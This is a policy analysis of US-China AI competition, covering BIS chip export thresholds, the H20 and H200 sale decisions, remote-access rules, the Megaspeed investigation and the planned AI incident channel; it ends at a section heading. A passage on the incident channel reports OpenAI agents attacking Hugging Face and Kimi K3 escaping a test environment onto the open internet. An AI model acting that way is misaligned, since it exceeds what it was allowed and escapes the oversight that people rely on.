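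Chinese developers have found ways to use less computing power. Many of their models activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Some companies also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. American developers have accused DeepSeek and others of doing this on a large scale without permission. Chan wants to stop it but doesn't think it explains China's progress, because Chinese laboratories also publish new methods that American researchers recognise as real advances.

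A shortage of the best chips matters much less for some purposes. The U.S.-China Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how Chinese factories use open-weight models and collect data from machines and production lines that developers can use to improve the models. Controls on training chips may do little to stop this. The same commission said in August that uneven data and companies' reluctance to share it were obstacles, according to Qazinform's *How China's data strategy could reshape the AI race*. Leaders who call chips China's main constraint are right about training frontier models but could be badly wrong about robots and factories.

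### Whether China is racing for AGI

Chan told Congress that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". They want to use AI in manufacturing, healthcare, education and government, and the national AI Plus programme promotes its use in such fields. He thinks China is running "several different AI races", over efficiency, adoption and robots, and that the United States could win the race to AGI but lose the others.

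American policy has often assumed otherwise. In 2024 the U.S.-China Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. People who take that view can point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about achieving AGI, and that Huawei's chairman expects AI agents to carry out tasks lasting months by 2030. Beijing's goals could also change once a Chinese company gets close to AGI.

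The evidence is hard to interpret because a government that wanted AI in every factory would buy many of the same chips and train many of the same engineers as one that wanted AGI. Open-weight releases are some evidence for Chan's view, because a country that expected the first AGI to bring decisive power would be unlikely to let its companies give away their best models. But companies that are behind also use free models to win customers, and they might stop releasing them if they took the lead. If Beijing began to concentrate its computing power in one or two laboratories and made them keep their results secret, that would be stronger evidence of a race to AGI.

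Military competition doesn't depend on the answer. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China describes a military that increasingly relies on AI, according to FDD's *China's Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025). The U.S.-China Commission says the Chinese military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips. A President who agreed with Chan about AGI could still have good reason to keep those chips from the Chinese military.

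Talk of a race can also help to start one. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, treated the story of a race and an actual race as separate dangers, and warned that they could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. An example with invented payoffs for the United States shows when the story matters:

| | China holds back | China races |
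|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4 | 0 |
| US races | 3 | 1 |

In this case, the United States does best if both countries hold back, but it should hold back only if it thinks China is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If China faces the same payoffs, its decision depends in the same way on what it expects of the United States. Suppose each government starts out 60 per cent confident that the other will hold back, and a year of speeches about winning reduces that to 40 per cent. Both will then race, although neither wanted to and neither has learned anything about the other's programme.

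If the payoff from racing alone were 5 instead of 3, the United States would do better by racing, whatever China did. Better intelligence about Beijing's aims would then not help with this decision. Part of the dispute over China is about this payoff. People who expect AGI to give its owner lasting dominance will put it high, while those who expect the winner to lose control of its own system will put it very low.

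### What advisers on China tell Congress

The U.S.-China Commission is the main public source of advice to Congress on all four beliefs. It usually holds six hearings a year, each led by a Republican and a Democrat, and its annual report runs to about 800 pages. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed two of its members for ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, described American political debate on these subjects as "often heated and not grounded in evidence". Commissioner Mike Kuiken said that part of the job was to improve literacy in Congress. In June 2026 the commission published *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack*, a glossary of technical terms intended partly for members of Congress.

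Outsiders can check only part of the U.S.-China Commission's advice. The commission receives classified briefings from the intelligence agencies, according to its *Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2025), and reports some of what it learns in classified form. In 2025 the classified material included a recommendation on competition with China in AI and other advanced technologies, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Secrecy protects sources, but it also prevents independent specialists like Chan from pointing out mistakes in the classified evidence.

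Congress is losing some of its public evidence about Chinese models. Khanna complained in his letter that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in these models, although the Trump administration, in its own AI plan, had told it to study both. CAISI could still be testing for both privately, but a legislator deciding whether government offices may use a Chinese model would not know the results.

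### The dialogue agreed in September

In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their governments use different names for the talks. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government on a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump said Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. That sounds like courtesy, and it doesn't show that Xi shares the ambitions of American laboratories.

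*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in charge of them. Each government could learn something about the other's aims from such exchanges. For example, if Chinese officials described how they test for loss of control, American officials would learn whether Beijing expects systems powerful enough to need such tests.

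Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the US and Chinese governments may already have agreed to about as much as their relationship allows. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he believes China is close enough to the US in AI to think it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder, but that talks could still help each side understand the risks. The same summit produced a $30 billion deal on tariffs, and China may have agreed to the dialogue partly to please Trump, so its willingness to talk doesn't prove good intentions.

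The incident channel will work only if each government hears about incidents from its own companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He suggested unauthorised access by an AI agent as one likely trigger. Chan expects the two governments would concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

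Either country could have to warn the other. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and in August Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet, according to Khanna's letter. A rule like Chan's, with a high threshold for harm, might not have required either government to tell the other about the Kimi K3 escape. Triolo's trigger would cover more incidents, but it would require Washington to tell Beijing about some of American companies' most embarrassing failures.

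## What the authors of the chip export rules understood

When BIS changes a chip rule, it publishes the exact thresholds and its reasons. In 2023 it also published replies to 43 public comments on the previous year's rule. These documents are the best public evidence of what American officials knew about AI chips when they wrote the rules. They need careful reading, because an agency that revises a rule has an interest in making its first attempt look reasonable.

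### Two thresholds joined by "and"

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) required a licence to export an AI chip to China if the chip reached both of two thresholds. The first was a speed score of 4,800, calculated as the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip could reach it with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The second was a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, not counting data moving to and from its memory.

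The link threshold was sensible because companies train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and slow links leave fast processors idle until they receive each other's results. A speed threshold alone would also have covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that went on sale the same month.

But the rules restricted only chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia only needed to lower one. Its A100 scored 4,992 for processing speed and had a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s. In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processing speed and a 400 GB/s link. It later made the H800 by cutting the H100's link from 900 GB/s to 400. Neither new chip needed a licence, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

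The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) almost certainly knew that a chip with a slower link would fall outside its rule, but it seems to have overestimated how much the slower link would hurt Chinese developers. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS wrote that it had "learned" that additional chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", which comes close to admitting that it lacked an important fact in 2022.

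BIS could probably have found this out in time, since engineers who train large models could have estimated how much a 400 GB/s link would slow training. It consulted its technical advisory committees, which draw heavily on industry, but it did not invite public comment before the rule took effect. BIS said that even six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and parts. That is a good argument against a long public consultation, but BIS could have consulted a few specialists confidentially in much less time.

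BIS also failed to define an "operation" clearly. The basic step in AI arithmetic multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which a manufacturer could count as one operation or two. A hypothetical chip that performs 200 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers would score 3,200 if each step counts as one operation and 6,400 if it counts as two, so the same chip could fall on either side of the threshold. BIS lacked only technical advice here. Companies pointed out the problem in public comments, and BIS worked with one of its advisory committees to fix it.

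### The formula that replaced them

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link threshold and defined two new measures:

Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP / die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations, as it does in manufacturers' data sheets. The die is the piece of silicon that holds the processor, and BIS counts only the area made with modern, non-planar transistors.

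A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. BIS put somewhat weaker chips in a lower band, which Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* calls a "gray zone". It covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to 5.92. Sellers could export these chips to China after notifying BIS, unless the government objected within 25 days.

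The density rule stops a buyer from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones. Suppose a maker divides an 800-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 8,000 into four 200-square-millimetre chips with a TPP of 2,000 each. Each small chip's TPP is well below 4,800, but its density is still 10, so it needs a licence. To avoid both bands, a designer usually has to make a large chip unusually slow.

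Nvidia did that with the H20. The table applies the formula to Nvidia's published specifications for the server versions of its chips. It uses the speeds without "sparsity" (a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation), as BIS requires.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
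| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

For the H100, 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, and dividing by a die of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 19.4. The H20's TPP is 32 below the lower band's threshold of 2,400 and its density is below 3.2, so in 2023 Nvidia didn't even have to notify BIS before selling it to China. The A800 and H800 now needed licences despite their slower links.

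### Why a slow chip can still be useful

The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP) but 19 per cent more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its own memory. Training a model mostly requires arithmetic, so the H20 is a poor choice for it. Running a trained model depends more on memory bandwidth, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token and does only about two operations with each.

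For example, a chip running a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters must read 70 gigabytes to produce each token, so for a single user the H100 can produce at most 48 tokens per second and the H20 at most 57. The H20 uses less than 3 per cent of its processing speed to do this, so its low processing speed, which is the only thing TPP measures, hardly matters.

Data centres usually handle many requests together, so each time the chip reads the parameters, it can use them for all the requests. In this example the H20 reaches the limit of its processing speed at about 37 simultaneous requests, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. These are simplified upper limits that leave out the memory each conversation needs. The H100 is also much quicker at reading a long document before it starts to answer. The H20 does have 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but a minister told that it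 had 15 per cent of the H100's power would underestimate it for much of the work that a company like DeepSeek would want it to do.

It is less clear that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made a mistake here. It described its 2023 thresholds as a way to control chips for AI training, and the H20 is bad at training. BIS also knew that fast memory was a sign of an advanced AI chip. In the same rule, it warned chip factories that a chip probably needed a licence if it combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data very quickly.

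Officials may have thought that running models mattered less than training them, which was a reasonable view in 2023. From late 2024, developers got better results by letting models write long chains of reasoning before answering and by training them on large numbers of their own attempts. Both methods require a model to produce far more text, which makes memory bandwidth more valuable. To set a better threshold in 2023, BIS would have needed an accurate forecast of how developers would use chips, which few people had.

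### The control on memory

In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of HBM itself to China. It required a licence for memory stacks with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre, a threshold that every HBM stack then in production exceeded. The restriction targeted Chinese companies such as Huawei, which needed separate HBM stacks to build their own AI chips. It did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so it did not stop Nvidia from selling the H20.

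BIS understood the importance of HBM for at least the last few months before it acted, so ignorance can't explain that part of the delay. In September 2024 Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, publicly urged South Korean manufacturers to supply their HBM to the United States and its allies. News reports had already described Chinese companies stockpiling HBM in expectation of a ban. Diplomacy may explain some of the delay, because two of the world's three main HBM manufacturers are South Korean.

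### A rule that nobody enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 addressed the risk that China might obtain chips through other countries. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the rule created a worldwide licence requirement, set limits for individual countries and controlled the parameters of advanced AI models. Britain was one of 18 allies with the easiest access. Most other countries had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, although large data-centre companies could apply for separate permission.

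The people who wrote the rule had correctly identified a problem. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded that month, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was among the top customers renting chips from Oracle and Google. He estimated that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. But a person could accept all of this and still think that requiring licences for the whole world was excessive.

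In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Commerce Department objected that the rule would burden American companies and offend the countries in its second tier. Neither objection depended on a new discovery about chips. BIS announced no replacement, and it did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

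### Thresholds drawn around two chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some applications to sell chips to China. To qualify, a chip had to have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The Bureau gave two examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, while the MI325X has about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s, according to AMD's specifications.

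BIS drafted its 2026 thresholds more carefully. In 2022 a chip avoided the controls if it fell below either threshold, but in 2026 it had to fall below both to qualify for the easier treatment. BIS also counted memory bandwidth, which it had left out of its earlier thresholds for processors.

However, the new limits are probably weak evidence of what BIS thought was safe. President Trump had announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of these two chips, and BIS issued the rule five weeks later to implement his decision, according to JD Supra. The TPP ceiling of 21,000 is more than four times the level at which a chip needs a licence. The officials who wrote the rule knew how powerful the H200 was, because they set the limits to include it.

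The conditions also suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) saw some of the risks. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and that officials will still deny licenses by default for chips shipped to China from third countries. BIS also required Chinese buyers to screen their customers. A laboratory can confirm a chip's speed, but BIS has to rely partly on the buyer to know who uses it afterwards.

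### How long known gaps stayed open

A gap in the controls that officials have already described in public is better evidence of delay than of ignorance, though critics often treat gaps as proof that officials didn't understand the technology. The table compares four gaps. Where BIS first described the problem in its October 2023 rule, the table uses the date of that rule as the starting point.

| Gap | Publicly identified | Closed | Delay | Likely reason |
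|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with slower links (A800 and H800) | November 2022 | 17 October 2023 | 11 months | BIS had underestimated the chips |
| Separate sales of HBM | 17 October 2023 | 2 December 2024 | 13 months | Unclear at first, then possibly diplomacy |
| Overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies | 17 October 2023 | 31 May 2026, unless the 2023 rule already covered them | 31 months or none | Disagreement about what the rule covered |
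| Remote access through foreign data centres | 17 October 2023 | 19 November 2026 | 37 months | Doubts about legal powers and disagreement over policy |

The starting date for HBM favors critics, because in October 2023 BIS only named HBM as a warning sign and did not say that China's access to it was a problem. For the other two, somebody may have noticed the problem earlier, since BIS said in 2023 that it was relying partly on press reports.

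In the same rule, BIS wrote that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips, and it extended licence requirements to some sales outside China. By May 2025, Mondaq was describing the existing rules as covering companies anywhere in the world with headquarters or a parent company in China. Yet BIS issued guidance on overseas subsidiaries on 31 May 2026, and officials disputed whether the rules had left a gap. Either BIS left a gap open for 31 months after describing the problem, or the subsidiaries had needed licences all along and the failure was in explaining or enforcing the rule.

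Remote access took longest to address. In October 2023, BIS described Chinese companies using restricted chips in foreign data centres and asked cloud companies what further regulation might help. But WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have expanded its powers.

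BIS now maintains that its 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" in China always covered chips in other countries that Chinese companies rented, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some lawyers saw that purpose at the time. Mondaq wrote that BIS had expanded its controls partly to stop Chinese companies from training models on foreign servers. But if BIS thought in 2023 that it had already banned such rentals, it is hard to see why the agency asked for ideas about regulating them, or later supported a bill to give itself the power to do so. More likely, officials understood the problem but disagreed, or were unsure, about whether they could and should stop it.

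In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited military uses. This was a much weaker measure than a general ban, and only a partial alternative to one. Agencies were apparently still divided when BIS finally issued its remote-access rule.

The new rule also lets Chinese companies rent a good deal of computing without a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule requires a licence when a data centre, or several linked ones, gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and the formula gives an exact limit of 757 H100s. At the speed DeepSeek reported, 757 H100s could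 repeat V3's 2.788 million chip-hours of training in about five months. BIS may have accepted that risk to spare ordinary business customers. It also gave existing providers 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access* (2026), so some Chinese companies can keep their present access into February 2027.

The clearest example of diplomacy overriding a known problem involves the Entity List, the American trade blacklist. In September 2025 BIS closed a loophole by extending the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) reports that in November, after trade talks with China, BIS suspended the change until 10 November 2026. Officials had kept the loophole closed for about six weeks, so they knew about it when they reopened it.

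Evidence that lobbying caused delays is weaker. A member of Congress submitted a comment passing on a constituent's complaint that the 2022 rule was too broad, and BIS narrowed several provisions after hearing from industry. Companies clearly influenced the rules, but the same revision restricted Nvidia's A800 and H800, so it hardly favored the biggest seller of AI chips.

### How much expertise BIS has

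The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has several hundred staff to control exports of all kinds of American goods with military uses, including aircraft parts and chemicals. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, complained that its budget was about $200 million, the cost of a few fighter jets. According to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia as recently as 2025. Many of the data centres where Chinese companies were renting chips were in that region.

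BIS also struggled to explain its first chip rule. Kendler, the official who presented it to the public, had received more than 100 questions before the briefing and warned that she would not get to all of them (Kendler 2022). One company later told BIS that the agency's staff had not seemed ready to advise on the rule. BIS replied that it had trained the staff who dealt with the public and had published written answers.

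Some of the US Commerce Department's technical work was very good and showed an understanding of how companies train large models. In 2023 the department asked for comments on an idea for chips that could train small models but not the largest ones. A manufacturer might let up to 256 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but limit their connection to anything outside the group to 1 GB/s.

BIS gets part of this expertise from industry through its advisory committees. Industry is a good source on how to define an operation but a riskier one on how much a restriction would hurt China, because the companies with the best information often want to sell there. BIS also asked the public for specific information on what Chinese chipmakers could produce. It was right to ask, because it says it designed the controls around goods that China needs but does not make itself. The request suggests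 that officials were unsure how quickly China could replace American chips.

### What Britain controls

The Department for Business and Trade administers Britain's own export controls through the Export Control Joint Unit. Most of the goods on the control list are there because of agreements with other countries. In April 2024 ministers added some quantum computers and chipmaking technologies but did not copy BIS's thresholds for AI chips.

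American export rules have often mattered more to British chip companies than British rules have. Graphcore, an AI chip designer in Bristol, stopped selling in China in 2023 and blamed American export controls, which can apply to most advanced chips made outside the United States. British approval can matter too. In 2022 Arm, the chip designer in Cambridge, reportedly decided not to offer Alibaba its most powerful processor designs because it expected the American and British governments to refuse a licence.

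British companies can usually buy Nvidia's chips without an American licence, but BIS's remote-access rule applies to data centres everywhere. A data centre operator in London will therefore need the US government's permission to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company. British ministers who want to attract data centres need to understand that rule, even though they cannot change it.

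## What the White House knew when it allowed and then restricted chip sales

BIS wrote its January 2026 rule to carry out a decision that Trump had already announced, so the rule reveals little about why he made it. Evidence of his reasons comes mostly from interviews, unnamed officials and the congressional hearings of December 2026. That evidence is patchier than a published regulation, and some of the people who supplied it may have wanted to protect themselves or blame a colleague.

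### The H20, restricted and then released

In early April 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, paid $1 million for a seat at a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. SoylentNews' *Trump caving on Nvidia H20 export curbs*, a reposted press article from that July, cites an NPR report that the administration then dropped a plan to restrict the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China. But on 15 April Nvidia disclosed that officials had told it the H20 would still need a licence, because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

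The administration relented in July, after Huang met Trump in Washington and American negotiators agreed a truce in the trade war. According to the reposted article, the United States promised to halt the H20 controls and China promised to restore supplies of rare earths, metals used in motors, electronics and weapons. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the sales to China.

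The administration had a written warning before it settled those terms. In late July, 20 people with experience in national security policy told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the H20 was well suited to running trained models, and that recent progress in AI came largely from that kind of computing. They expected the Chinese military to use the chips, and feared that Beijing would ask for more concessions once it saw that export controls were negotiable.

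Trump defended the deal in August by calling the H20 obsolete. That was a fair description of its processing speed, but the chip reads its memory faster than the H100, which the US government still refused to sell to China. His remark suggests that he had heard how old the design was but not what the chip was good for, although he may have just chosen the description that made the deal look better. If he mainly wanted the rare earths, a better briefing on the chip's memory might not have changed his decision.

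### The H200 and a dozen conversations

The next decision was whether to let China buy Nvidia's H200. In a television interview on 24 November 2025, reported in Euro2day's *Στο γραφείο Τραμπ η απόφαση για εξαγωγές Nvidia στην Κίνα*, Lutnick said Trump was listening to "many different advisers" and would decide for himself. Lutnick said America could either sell China some chips and have it use American technology, or refuse and run the AI race alone. He did not mention the option of selling China a weaker chip. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance.

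By then Beijing had told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, which was new evidence about Chinese demand. An adviser could have told Trump that China no longer needed American chips, or that it was holding out for better ones. The two readings supported opposite policies, so Trump needed someone to tell him which was more likely.

Trump seems to have consulted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, more than anyone else. In December, Lutnick said that the two had discussed the H200 "more than a dozen times" before Trump approved it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Spoke To Trump*. Lutnick did not say how often Trump had spoken with people who disagreed with Huang. Huang argued that Chinese developers who got used to Chinese chips would gain expertise that could eventually challenge America's lead, while those who worked on Nvidia's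 chips would stay partly dependent on the United States.

Lutnick was unlikely to correct any slant in Huang's advice, because he heard much of it himself. Strathmore's *Video of Nvidia CEO Saying He Spoke to Lutnick Most Resurfaces* describes a Commerce Department video from September 2025 in which Huang called Lutnick "the person I talk to most in the administration". Huang has also told senators that he gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). None of this shows that Huang bought the decision, and the April restriction came even after a very expensive dinner. But his access gave him far more chances to persuade Trump than the 20 security specialists got from one letter to Lutnick.

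A year later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He was explaining how restricted chips had reached China, and he did not withdraw his case for selling there. But his argument to Trump had also been about geopolitics, specifically how China would behave if America refused to sell.

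Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China and that the government would receive 25 per cent of the proceeds. The administration arranged this under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the committees that handle trade, object that Section 232 is meant for imports that threaten national security, according to UA.News' *US Congressional Democrats investigate permission to sell Nvidia H200 chips to China*.

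### What the licences allowed

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the figure in November, and the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) gives the details. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips in those applications, so BIS allowed about a quarter.

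An approval is only permission to sell. Nvidia described its H200 shipments as "limited" and said in November that it had stopped them, although it still held licences. Nobody outside the companies and the government seems to know how many chips arrived, so a politician who says Trump sent China almost 900,000 chips is claiming much more than the evidence supports.

The committee named four of the buyers. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000, together 31 per cent of the total. According to Arora's *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*, all four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Being on the list doesn't prove that a company would let the military use its chips. But the Pentagon takes part in licensing, so BIS could easily have asked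 what the Pentagon knew about each buyer.

BIS told the Associated Press that it had a "long track record of transparency with Congress" about these licences. If so, some legislators could have known the figures months before the public did. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, had to use a special power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish them, and did so only after Nvidia's dealings with China had become a scandal.

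### The case for selling

The simplest argument for allowing the sales is that they would raise money. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, the approved sales would be worth about $22 billion, of which the government would get $5.5 billion. Nvidia could spend part of the rest on designing its next chips, which would help keep American developers ahead.

Huang also argues that selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology. They have written years of software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to Huawei's takes time and skilled people. When they buy from Nvidia, Huawei may lose both a sale and the customer feedback its engineers would use to improve the next version. If Chinese laboratories still depend on American chips in 2030, a future President can threaten to cut them off. Cutting them off now uses up that threat and gives Huawei a protected market.

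Supporters can add that the United States can sell chips without giving up its lead. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said America should get the most advanced chips first and get more of them than any other country. The H200 is a generation behind Blackwell, so selling it is compatible with that principle. Supporters can also cite Lutnick's reported warning to Trump in November 2026 that tougher action on chips would start a trade war, and a shortage of rare earths would hurt American factories, including those that make weapons.

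### The case against

Critics first point to the amount of computing power approved for sale. Based on Huawei's published specifications, the 879,868 approved American chips have at least 2.3 times the total processing performance of all the Ascend 950PRs Huawei expected to make in 2026. Even BYD, which received the smallest of the four named approvals, could use its 4,000 chips to repeat DeepSeek V3's training run in about a month.

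The 20 security specialists also argued in their July 2025 letter that "more chips for China means fewer chips for the US". This is true only when Nvidia cannot meet demand, but buyers have faced shortages for much of the AI boom.

Both sides' arguments depend on whether American chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Nvidia's sales add 100 units of computing power to China's supply this year. If the lost business leads Huawei to make 30 fewer units in each of the next five years, China ends up with 50 units less overall, though it gets the extra computing power first. If Huawei makes only 10 fewer units each year, China ends up with 50 units more. Nobody in the administration appears to have published an estimate of how much Huawei's production would fall, and Huang's argument is weak without one.

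The available evidence favours the critics in the short run. Huawei has raised the price of one of its Ascend chips, which suggests that it can already sell all it makes and would lose few customers to the H200. Beijing's instruction to avoid the H20 also weakens Huang's argument, because a government that wants independence from American chips can tell its companies to buy Huawei's even when Nvidia's are on sale. But Huang could reply that the effect he expects takes years, and that Beijing would find the instruction harder to enforce if Chinese laboratories objected.

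The threat to cut China off later is also less valuable than it sounds. The US government restricted sales of the H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed the decision within three months, partly because China could withhold rare earths.

| Disagreement | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do Nvidia's sales reduce Huawei's later output? | Factual | Huawei's orders and investment before and after H200 deliveries |
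| Would the buyers let the Chinese military use the chips? | Factual | Intelligence on the buyers and their customers |
| How would Beijing retaliate against a ban? | Factual | Its response to earlier restrictions, as a rough guide |
| How much revenue justifies a given risk? | Values | No further evidence |
| Is a calmer relationship with China worth a smaller lead in AI? | Mostly values | A better estimate of how much of the lead is at stake |

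### What officials knew about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, had reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's chips, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) says Commerce opened an investigation into the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Singaporean police and agents from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time (no relation to Nvidia's Jensen Huang). The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the investigation.

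Nvidia's own ban on Megaspeed may not have worked. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports a claim by Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, that Megaspeed kept buying chips after the ban. McGuire also asked whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Adding Megaspeed to the Entity List would have applied to every seller of American goods, not only Nvidia.

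People without a security clearance could also have learned of the problem. On 13 May 2026, Culper Research published a 40-page report on Jensen Huang's links to Alice Huang, according to Rediff's *Nvidia-China chip row exposes Trump administration rift* (2026). Culper is a short seller, which profits if a company's share price falls, so officials had reason to check its claims before believing them.

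*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, Axios, 2026) reported, from six unnamed sources, that a classified memo in the same month warned Trump and other officials about Jensen Huang's personal relationship with Alice Huang, whom American intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent. China denies it, and the Justice Department has not reached a conclusion. Trump afterwards received Jensen Huang at the White House on 29 September to discuss AI safety, and gave him the National Medal of Science in October.

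The sources also told Axios that Trump approved action against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick and his under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, delayed it. In November, several Cabinet members, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, argued with Lutnick in the Situation Room and then took the dispute to the Oval Office. Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the restrictions, and then said, "Let's get it done." Lutnick allegedly offered to "develop some options and come back", but nothing had happened six days later.

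A Commerce Department spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations. When Bessent complained publicly on 13 November, he named the four agencies that had wanted Megaspeed blacklisted: Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative. Trump later said that he had not lost confidence in Lutnick and that Lutnick had "a natural business instinct".

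### Why Commerce might have waited

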